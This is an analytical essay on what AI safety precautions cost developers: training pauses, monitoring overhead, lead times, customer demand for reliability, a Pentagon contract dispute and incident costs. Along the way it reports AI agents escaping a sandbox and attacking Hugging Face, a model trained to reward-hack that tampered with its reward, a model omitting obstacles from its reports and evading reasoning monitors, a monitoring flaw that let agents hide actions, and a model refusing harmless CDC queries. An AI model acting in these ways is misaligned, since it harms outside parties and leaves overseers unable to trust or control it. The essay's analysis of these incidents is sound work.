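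The time staff lose to smaller controls probably adds up too. Anthropic has cut the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights and blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Staff must now request access they used to have, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much time this takes.

### Compute for monitoring and safety research

After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026, OpenAI began to monitor far more of its training. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference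 compute being monitored.

That percentage can be turned into time. OpenAI's compute has been growing fourfold a year. If a share x of its work consists of monitored inference, the same work now needs 1 + 0.2x times as much compute, which OpenAI would otherwise have reached

12 × ln(1 + 0.2x) / ln 4

months earlier. If all its work needed monitoring, OpenAI would be about seven weeks behind where it would have been. If a quarter did, which is perhaps more realistic, it would be a little under two weeks behind. The gap is permanent but stays the same size, as long as the monitored share doesn't rise. So a year of monitoring at that level costs about as much as a single two-week stop.

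Safety research also uses chips, though there appears to be no public figure for how many. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. It dissolved the team the following year. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk, because a fifth of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2023 is little more than 1% of what it had two years later.

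Some safety research pays for itself by improving the product. A model can learn *reward hacking*, which means collecting the reward in training without doing the task. In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month. Its staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration, and put each one back only after fixing it. Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model was willing to break out of a test environment and tamper with its own reward, while the company's released models did nothing as bad. Customers who pay for working code don't want a model that fakes it, so preventing reward hacking probably makes commercial sense too.

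The freeze doesn't seem to have kept Anthropic from leading either. On 9 June, a few weeks later, it released Claude Fable 5, which ranked first on the ECI. This is weak evidence, since much of Fable 5's training may have happened before the freeze.

### The pauses of 2026

Before 2026, there was little public evidence about pauses. Since then, both leading companies have stopped parts of their training, and OpenAI has cancelled a release.

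After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to sell. It held its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August. OpenAI hasn't published when that run would otherwise have gone ahead. The run was on hold on 18 August, so the delay was at least ten days, and if the hold began in late July, it was about five weeks. Anthropic, which had found similar incidents of its own, stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and most were running again by the end of August.

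OpenAI stopped again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training of its most capable models resumed on 1 October, though OpenAI disclosed this only on 23 October. The pause therefore lasted less than a month.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, after it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised, or at telling them what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) dates its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, to 17 November. The gap was between two and a half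 and seven weeks, depending on the day in October that OpenAI had planned.

The new model still had problems after the extra weeks. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found it more likely than the original GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. Fixing these problems before release would have taken longer, so the delay reflects only the precautions OpenAI chose and may understate what adequate ones require.

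The table converts each case into points on the ECI at 15 points a year, the higher of Epoch AI's two estimates. It assumes that all of the developer's progress stopped.

| Precaution (2026) | Time | ECI points if everything had stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discards three days of a training run after signs of reward hacking | 3 days | 0.1 |
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments | About a month | 1.3 |
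| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models | 2 weeks | 0.6 |
| OpenAI holds its largest planned run until 28 August | 10 days to 5 weeks | 0.4–1.4 |
| OpenAI stops training its most capable models in September | Less than a month | Under 1.3 |
| OpenAI replaces GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra | 2½ to 7 weeks | 0.7–1.9 |
| Anthropic delays a new model's initial training over theft | More than a month | Over 1.3 |
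| Anthropic postpones its next flagship, as announced in November | 6 weeks or more | 1.7 or more |

If the last two rows concern the same model, that model is at least ten weeks late. Anthropic's descriptions don't settle whether they do.

The money lost in a pause is small by comparison. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or nearly $1 billion a week. Its largest training run, which produced Astra, used more than 100,000 AI chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That is about 6% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025 if each chip counts as one H100, and more if the chips are newer. If the paused runs used a tenth of OpenAI's compute and those chips stood idle for two weeks, the company would have wasted about $190 million, or 0.4% of the year's compute budget. The loss was probably smaller,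 because smaller-scale training continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and could use some of the chips.

### Why a two-week pause isn't a two-week delay

The table's last column assumes that everything stopped, which did not happen. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both companies were slowing some releases and OpenAI was pausing some work, but neither was stopping.

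The length of a pause in one kind of training can overstate the real delay, because the rest of the company keeps working. Researchers can plan the next run, clean up data or test ideas at small scale, and final training runs use only a minority of research compute. A pause also doesn't affect models that have already finished training. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large run, which it had meant for future versions of Astra. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the two companies' pauses, similarly guesses that Claude Fable 5.1 had probably finished training well before its release and spent the last few weeks in clearance. In both cases, any delay customers saw would come in a later model.

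A pause can also delay work for longer than its official length, because work doesn't all restart on the same day. On 18 August, when OpenAI described its two-week pause, a significant number of workloads were still waiting for staff to move them to more secure systems. On 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experiments. Researchers use those experiments to decide what to put into the next big run, so the effect of holding them back may not show for months. At the end of August, some high-risk environments at Anthropic were waiting for a person to review them.

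The cost of a pause also depends on what a company pauses. The riskiest environments are often those in which a model uses tools, writes code and works on a computer for hours, and customers currently pay most for these skills. According to the same commentary, Anthropic's pause in these environments plausibly cost much more than its pause in cyber testing. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

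It's hard for outsiders to estimate more than a range for how long precautions delay a developer. The summer's held run may have delayed OpenAI's next model by several weeks or not at all, and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra now makes it hard to tell which. If the held run was going to produce a successor anyway, the delays from the hold and the cancellation may have overlapped.

### How the delays compare with leads

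The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place on the ECI changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks per model. The longer delays in the table last about as long, so on these figures a careful developer could lose its whole time in first place to one precaution.

However, the 17 changes are between models, and not always between companies. Based on Epoch AI's published release dates and scores, eight were one OpenAI model replacing another. A company's median stretch in first place was about eleven weeks, and OpenAI had three stretches of roughly six or seven months. Between 29 February 2024 and 9 June 2026, OpenAI was in first place on 80% of days, Anthropic on 15% and Google on 5%.

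By a rough estimate from these dates, if OpenAI had released every model two weeks later and its rivals had changed nothing, it would still have led on 74% of days. If it had released every model six weeks later, it would have led on 60%. So OpenAI could have had a delay like Anthropic's November postponement before every release and still led on most days. The calculation leaves out any compounding, which would make the losses larger.

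The result is very different for a company with a shorter lead. Google held first place twice, for 16 and 23 days. If it had released those two models four weeks later, it would never have held first place during the period.

In September 2026, the leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was about 2 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. At the frontier's usual speed of 15 points a year, a developer that stops completely for two weeks falls behind by about 0.6 points (15 × 2/52). To lose its lead, OpenAI would have had to stop completely for about seven weeks while Anthropic kept going at that speed.

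One reasonable reading of these numbers is that pauses are small compared with differences in resources. At the end of 2025, xAI was nine months behind OpenAI in compute, which is equivalent to about 11 ECI points, or nearly 20 pauses of two weeks each. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. Even doubled, none of the delays in the table comes close to that gap, so no single delay would let a Chinese developer overtake the leading American one.

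The other reading is that the leading companies are already so well matched in resources that a difference of weeks decides which of them is first. The race to overtake Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025 and the autumn of 2026 both fit this. Zvi judged that Anthropic clearly had the best offering in late October, at least until GPT-6.2 arrived. He might have judged differently if GPT-6.1 Astra had been good enough to release on schedule.

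Both readings can be right, as the race models suggested, if resources decide which companies are in the leading group and a difference of a few weeks decides who is ahead within it. But who is ahead on a given day partly depends on measurement. In one edition of Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.5 Pro is 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, and in another it is 0.8 points behind, so the two editions differ on which company led in June 2026.

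The value of a few weeks in first place is also unclear. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first three months of 2026 while OpenAI held first place on the index throughout, so customers were evidently buying something other than the top general score.

A pause also sets a developer back less if its rivals pause too. In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back parts of their reinforcement learning, so between them much of the delay cancelled out. The companies hadn't agreed to this. Both had just had serious incidents, and a developer can't count on its rivals having incidents at the same time.

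### Why the cost could grow

These conversions are all based on the frontier's recent rate of progress. If AI systems make research faster, a developer would lose more progress with each week of delay. In a two-week stop, it would lose 1.2 ECI points at a rate of 30 points a year. At 60 points a year it would lose 2.3, more than the September gap between the top two models.

Developers are at least preparing for AI that speeds up its own development. Zvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Anthropic warns in its S-1, quoted by Mint, that using AI in its own research may make its models advance faster than its safety and security measures. It adds that much of its evidence about the pace of progress comes from lagging indicators.

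A pause may also take away a tool that researchers work with. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code in its research clusters, and it restored more limited access fairly quickly. If AI doubles researchers' output, two weeks without it set them back one week at their AI-assisted pace. If AI quadruples their output, as Anthropic estimated for Claude Mythos Preview, they lose a week and a half. A pause of the same length therefore delays research more as the models improve.

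A pause could also slow a developer's research even after the pause ends. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that research speeds up by 9% for each ECI point, so a developer that falls 0.6 points behind would do research about 5% more slowly than it otherwise would. This slowdown would fade unless the speedup per point rose above their 15% threshold.

AI could speed up safety work as well, which would shorten the pauses. Before it resumed training in October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. They found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web systems use. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. If a two-week pause shrank to one week while the frontier moved twice as fast, it would set a developer back by the same number of points as today.

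Whether safety work keeps up with AI development depends on how much of it still needs people. In the spring, Anthropic was producing new training environments faster than its system could vet them, and a person had to rule on each one that the system flagged. Some reviewers dismissed real problems as false alarms. Outside checks are also slow because they need people. In October the research organisations METR and Redwood Research disclosed several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

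## Whether business customers reward reliability

A precaution that delays a developer by weeks can still be profitable if customers will pay more for the result. Business customers are the most likely to do so. Someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot can ask again, but a company that uses a model to handle its orders, accounts or software bears the loss when the model makes a mistake, leaks a client's data or does something nobody approved.

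Suppose an insurer uses a model to process 100,000 claims a month. If the model mishandles 1% of them and each mistake costs $50 to fix, the mistakes cost $50,000 a month. A model that mishandles 0.5% would save $25,000 a month, so the insurer should be willing to pay up to that much more for it. If the first model costs $20,000 a month, the insurer could pay more than twice as much for the second and still save money.

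Reliability matters even more on long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step task without a mistake about 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 95%.

But the insurer doesn't care whether the developer reduced the errors through more careful testing, a larger model or better data. Demand for reliability therefore helps cautious developers only if caution is a good way to achieve it.

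### A safety method that made a better product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best historical example of such a method. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on AI safety, published an influential version in 2017 as a way to teach a system goals that are hard to write down. People pick the better of two answers. The developer trains a separate model to predict their choices, then trains the language model to produce answers that the separate model scores highly.

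In 2022 OpenAI applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to its GPT-3 language models. Its human raters preferred answers from an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The new models did slightly worse on some standard tests, a loss researchers call an "alignment tax", but OpenAI found a way to recover much of it. It then used RLHF in ChatGPT, which became far more popular than GPT-3. This safety method almost certainly helped OpenAI's products more than it hurt them.

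However, RLHF didn't give careful developers a lasting advantage, because nearly every major developer adopted it within a couple of years, whatever its attitude to risk. RLHF also improves only what people notice when they compare answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users too much, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

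### What Anthropic's customer figures show

When it announced a $13 billion funding round in September 2025, Anthropic (2025) attributed its growth to its technical talent, its "focus on safety" and its frontier research, and said that all three underpin the performance and reliability of its models. This is the company's own account, written for customers and investors, and it doesn't separate the effect of safety from the effects of talent and research.

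The S-1 contains more reliable numbers. Anthropic calculated them itself for a document meant to sell its shares, but they are probably accurate because US law penalises false statements in such documents. The Indian Express reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from just over 950 the year before. About 250 of them spent $10 million or more, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026).

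Anthropic also reported a net revenue retention rate of about 900%. This means that the customers it had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, counting those who left as spending nothing.

Total revenue grew even faster. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up 1,206% from a year earlier, or about 13 times as much. If the two growth figures cover comparable periods, roughly two-thirds of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers it already had a year earlier.

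The growth was also broad. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied 36% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 21% in the third. Between those quarters, revenue from the top five roughly doubled, while revenue from all other customers rose from about $3 billion to about $13 billion.

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". A company that found Claude unreliable could have cut its spending within days, so Anthropic's growth is good evidence that customers found the product useful.

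It is much weaker evidence that they were paying for safety. Morningstar's analyst attributes part of the rise to customers using more agents, which take more steps and process more text on each task. When an agent fails and tries again, the customer pays for both attempts. Some of the spending also came from accounts that broke Anthropic's rules. Mint thinks these accounts, which brought in 5% to 7% of revenue, probably include other AI companies that were training their own models on Claude's answers.

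In the first half of 2026, the research firm Futurum surveyed 820 people who make decisions about AI platforms. Futurum's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports that 55% named reliability and the handling of made-up answers as a top challenge in adopting generative AI, and 53% named privacy and security. Productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%) were the leading measures of success.

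Futurum does research and advisory work for many technology companies, and the article doesn't say whether anyone sponsored the survey. A language model wrote the article and no editor checked it, so the percentages deserve some caution. Even if they are right, they don't show that buyers who name reliability as a problem will pay for it. A buyer may worry about errors in every model on the market and still choose the cheapest, or the one that writes the best code.

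Payment records from a bank or card company with no stake in the result would be better evidence. If one developer's models became noticeably less reliable for a few months, the records would show whether customers moved to a rival and whether they came back.

### Other reasons to buy Claude

The most obvious rival explanation is that Claude is good at writing software. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use Claude for software and office work. By February 2026, the company's coding tool, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year.

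Coding ability and reliability overlap, because programmers can usually run code to see whether it works. Programmers are among the customers best placed to notice errors and switch to a better product. But they mostly notice whether the code works, and an AI developer can improve that without being more careful about catastrophic risks.

Distribution has probably also helped. Anthropic's spending on sales, marketing and partnerships rose 26-fold in a year, to $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026, while revenue rose 14-fold. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude through their cloud services, so their customers can add it to existing accounts.

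These cloud sales make Anthropic's revenue harder to compare with its rivals'. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), Anthropic uses gross accounting, which inflates its revenue relative to companies that report net. Gross accounting generally counts the full price the customer paid, including the reseller's share. Part of Anthropic's apparent lead in sales may therefore come from its accounting method.

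Low prices probably explain little of the growth. Open-weight models from Chinese developers usually cost less to run, and customers who cared mainly about price could have used those.

The third quarter of 2026 offers a rough test. Revenue grew by about 147% in the second quarter, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, but by only 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion. Zvi attributes the slowdown to several causes: users disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, Claude Fable's data-retention rules put some customers off, and demand may be seasonally weak in those months.

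If customers were buying mainly because they trusted Anthropic to be careful, a few unpopular models shouldn't have mattered much. But its reputation may also have changed, since the company admitted that summer that its models had broken into outside systems. Growth of 147% in a quarter was also bound to slow eventually. Zvi expects a strong fourth quarter because he thinks Claude Opus 5.5 is the best model available. If he is right, that would fit the view that sales follow model quality.

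Anthropic's message to its new shareholders also differed from its message in 2025. The Indian Express reports that in the S-1 the company describes releasing more capable models as essential to attracting customers, and warns that stronger safeguards can delay those models and weaken its competitive position.

### Who pays for safety in a supply chain

Customers could want safer models and still not get enough safety, because it isn't clear who should pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this problem mathematically, with one AI developer, the provider, selling access to several competing firms. In its example, travel agencies use chatbots that might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. If that happens, the agency, rather than the provider, suffers the damaged reputation or fine.

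The game has four steps. The provider decides how much to spend on making its model safer. Each firm then bargains with the provider over a fee. Next, each firm decides whether to add safety training of its own, and finally the firms compete for customers. A firm's cost for each unit it produces is

c = a + b/N^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how much accidents cost the firm, and β is how quickly safety training reduces them. N is the total amount of useful safety data behind the firm's version of the model:

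N = k + n^ρ

Here k is data the firm pays for, and n is data from the provider, including a small amount the model starts with. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful for any one firm's work than the firm's own data.

Each firm's target for N depends on how much accidents and data cost it. The firm buys whatever the provider hasn't supplied, and buys nothing if the provider has already met the target. Extra spending by the provider therefore lets firms spend less, but it never lowers the total.

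The provider's spending goes further because it improves the model that every firm uses. If ten travel agencies each train their chatbot not to give legal advice, they pay for much the same work ten times, while the provider can do it once for all of them. The provider doesn't pay for accidents, but it still gains from this work because firms will pay a higher fee for a safer model.

But the provider collects only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose there are ten firms, each with a target of 8 units, ρ is 0.5, and all data costs the same. The provider charges a flat subscription and has enough bargaining power to keep half the gain. By Tsoy's formulas, it chooses n = 6.25, which is worth 2.5 units to each firm, and each firm buys the other 5.5. If the provider could collect the whole gain, it would choose n = 25, which is worth 5 units to each firm, and each firm would buy only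 3.

In this example, every firm reaches its target either way, so the products are equally safe. However, the industry wastes money by buying about 60 units of data when 54 would be enough. The firms would pay the provider to do more, but each negotiates its fee separately, so none has a reason to pay for a benefit that also goes to the other nine.

The total can fall short when the provider supplies more than the firms' target, because the firms then buy nothing and nobody makes up for what the provider leaves out. If the provider charges for each use, as Anthropic mostly does, Tsoy's formulas imply that in this situation it always invests less than would be best for the provider, the firms and their customers combined. This is because it keeps only part of what the firms gain and none of what their customers gain.

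Competition leads firms to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. With ten firms selling moderately similar products, and β equal to 1, each firm's target is twice the level that would maximise the industry's profits. But having more competitors also reduces each firm's profit, which lowers the target.

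This result doesn't contradict the race models, in which competition between developers weakens precautions. Tsoy's model has competing customers but, in its main version, only one developer, so it can't show whether a careful developer would take business from a careless one. Tsoy also assumes that more safety data never makes a model less useful, which rules out customers disliking a precaution. The analysis covers ordinary accidents, such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks.

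### Harms that customers never see

Business customers reward safety when they can see a failure and have to pay for it. An insurer can count mishandled claims, and a software company can count the times an agent deleted the wrong file. But customers usually can't see tail risks, which are rare and very large harms, and usually don't have to pay for them.

A customer can't easily judge the risk of a rare disaster from its own experience. If a company has run 10,000 tasks without a serious accident, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 3,300. One supplier's model might cause a disaster once in a million tasks and another's once in a billion, but this customer would almost certainly see no disasters from either.

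Even a customer that knew the difference would have little reason to pay for it. If a company worth $50 million uses a model that causes $10 billion of damage, it can lose at most $50 million, or 0.5% of the harm. In Tsoy's model, b includes only the costs that firms pay themselves, so it excludes damage to outsiders unless a court or regulator makes the firms pay for it. Fines for accidents would raise b, and firms would then want more safety.

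Business demand helps with tail risks when they have the same cause as everyday failures. One example is the overstepping that helped persuade OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers would notice it in their daily work, and in a much more capable model it could lead to a disaster.

But a customer that uses the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, to write software or answer emails has no way to notice that the model was better at evading monitoring in some of OpenAI's tests. Customer complaints may even make a model seem more trustworthy without making it safer, if the developer trains away the errors that customers complain about and leaves the underlying problem in place.

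### Buyers who penalise caution

Some precautions make the product worse for the customer. A model that refuses to help design biological weapons protects the public, but this precaution affects honest customers only when the model occasionally refuses a harmless request.

In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), presumably because questions about disease can resemble questions about weapons. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked promptly with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

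Developers can limit this cost by loosening safeguards for customers they have checked. Anthropic offers national security agencies a separate version of Claude, called Claude Gov, whose terms allow offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But each exception takes staff time, and a developer that makes many exceptions has to be good at checking who its customers are.

Data retention is another example. A developer that temporarily keeps customers' prompts can look for misuse that isn't obvious from a single request, such as an attack split into dozens of innocent-looking questions. But a law firm or hospital may not want anyone to keep its prompts. Privacy and security were almost as common a worry as reliability in Futurum's survey, so what buyers commonly ask for can conflict with a precaution against misuse.

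Zvi lists data retention among the reasons for Anthropic's slow third quarter but doesn't estimate how much business the company lost over it. If Claude Fable's retention rules exist to catch misuse, a less careful rival could win these customers by deleting their data sooner.

### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest case of a buyer punishing a developer for restricting how its model is used involves the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to drop every restriction on the department's use of Claude and to accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

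These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the department used its models. It justified them by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

The department had as much reason as any customer to want a weapon that works, but it wanted to judge for itself whether it did. For a military buyer, a model that might refuse an order is unreliable, whatever the reason. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May 2026, Judge Gregory Katsas raised the concern that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work".

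On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, and agencies including the Treasury and the State Department began to drop Claude within days.

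Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the exclusion. The company told a court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But the Pentagon agreement itself was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.3% of the $35 billion Anthropic earned in the year to September 2026. A smaller company that depended on government work might not have survived, and would have had a much stronger reason to give in.

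The government also still wanted Claude. On March 4, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", one of his deputies emailed Amodei a new contract draft with the message "we are very close here". In April Anthropic gave government partners access to Claude Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news reports described the National Security Agency and NASA as already using it. Capability seems to have mattered a lot even to the buyer that objected most to Anthropic's caution.

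Anthropic challenged the ban in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and the judge found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also blocked the wider ban across federal agencies.

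On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in this case covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system. The majority decided that it doesn't require bad intent, but the dissenting judge would have required malice. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence that persuaded the majority included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency.

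The two courts also disagree about what Anthropic was punished for. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit attributed the exclusion to the failed contract talks and saw no link to Anthropic's public advocacy. On that account, Anthropic lost the customer simply because it kept a precaution. On the California court's account, keeping quiet might have spared it the wider ban, though probably not the loss of the contract.

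On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the full court has reversed similar rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

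For now, the department can order contractors to stop using Anthropic's products in their work for it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that the decision could also let the government act against other suppliers that set conditions. An ordinary business that dislikes a developer's terms can only switch developers, but the department can also affect what its suppliers buy.

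In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use", a rule that also applies to Anthropic's rivals. To win these contracts, a developer has to give up its own limits on lawful military uses, however careful it is in other ways. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon deal "safety theater", though he was describing a competitor that had just won the business.

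## What an AI incident costs the developer that causes it

Customers seldom see a tail risk coming, but an incident shows part of it to everyone at once. If the developer responsible then pays heavily, careful rivals gain by having avoided the same mistake. That would undercut the third step of the popular argument, in which outsiders bear the harm and nobody punishes the developer. An incident can cost a developer in several ways:

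- Customers may leave, or new ones may choose a rival.
- Investors may value the company at less, which makes it more expensive to raise money.
- Governments may open inquiries, impose fines or restrict its work.
- Victims may sue for damages.
- Staff may leave, and recruits may turn down offers.
- The developer may have to stop training or hold back a model while it fixes the cause.

The costs of an incident deter a developer from taking risks only if they are large compared with what the developer saves by taking them. Suppose a precaution costs $200 million and lowers the chance of an incident by five percentage points. A developer that cares only about money will skip the precaution unless an incident would cost it more than $4 billion.

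### The Hugging Face breach and the inquiries

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents running on the models got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. According to California, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it.

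The official response built up over four months. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California opened a formal investigation the same month and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Senators from both parties also sent OpenAI questions in September. One, Republican Josh Hawley, called its leaders' decisions "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

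California sued OpenAI on November 16. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which is close to the definition of risk acceptance. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the claims.

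The fines could be tiny or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business arm, would owe $400,000 between them, or about four minutes of OpenAI's revenue. If the court instead counted each customer OpenAI misled, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion.

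California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it objects to, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That may be a weak threat, since OpenAI loses money and may have little profit to give up. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could hurt more, especially if it delayed training for longer than the company's own pauses, which lasted a few weeks.

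### Whether OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion or $70 billion

OpenAI's revenue grew quickly after the breach, to $10 billion from July to September, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. OpenAI also said its annualised revenue from business customers doubled over the same three months. Businesses have the most to lose from a careless supplier, so this is fairly strong evidence that they did not leave in large numbers.

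In late September, several news outlets put OpenAI's total annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, at about $70 billion. OpenAI's own figure was $50 billion (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). The higher number came from information that investors had received so that they could compare OpenAI with Anthropic.

Anthropic reports revenue gross, including the cloud companies' cut of its sales, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. A person familiar with the matter gave CNBC a similar explanation for its $68 billion figure, but mentioned partnerships with companies such as the chip maker Nvidia, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.

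OpenAI's quarterly revenue of $10 billion supports an annualized figure of $50 billion on the company's own method. If sales grew steadily through the quarter, September would have brought in about $3.8 billion, or $45 billion a year, and the rate at the end of the month would have been higher still. On the same method, a figure of $70 billion would require $5.8 billion in September alone, which would put average monthly sales in July and August below the spring's.

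The higher figure is more useful for comparing the two companies. The same arithmetic gives Anthropic about $76 billion a year by September. OpenAI was about two-thirds of Anthropic's size by OpenAI's method and about nine-tenths by Anthropic's. Both OpenAI figures come from a private company that was raising money at the time, so they are less reliable than the accounts in Anthropic's S-1.

### Why growth after the breach does not make it free

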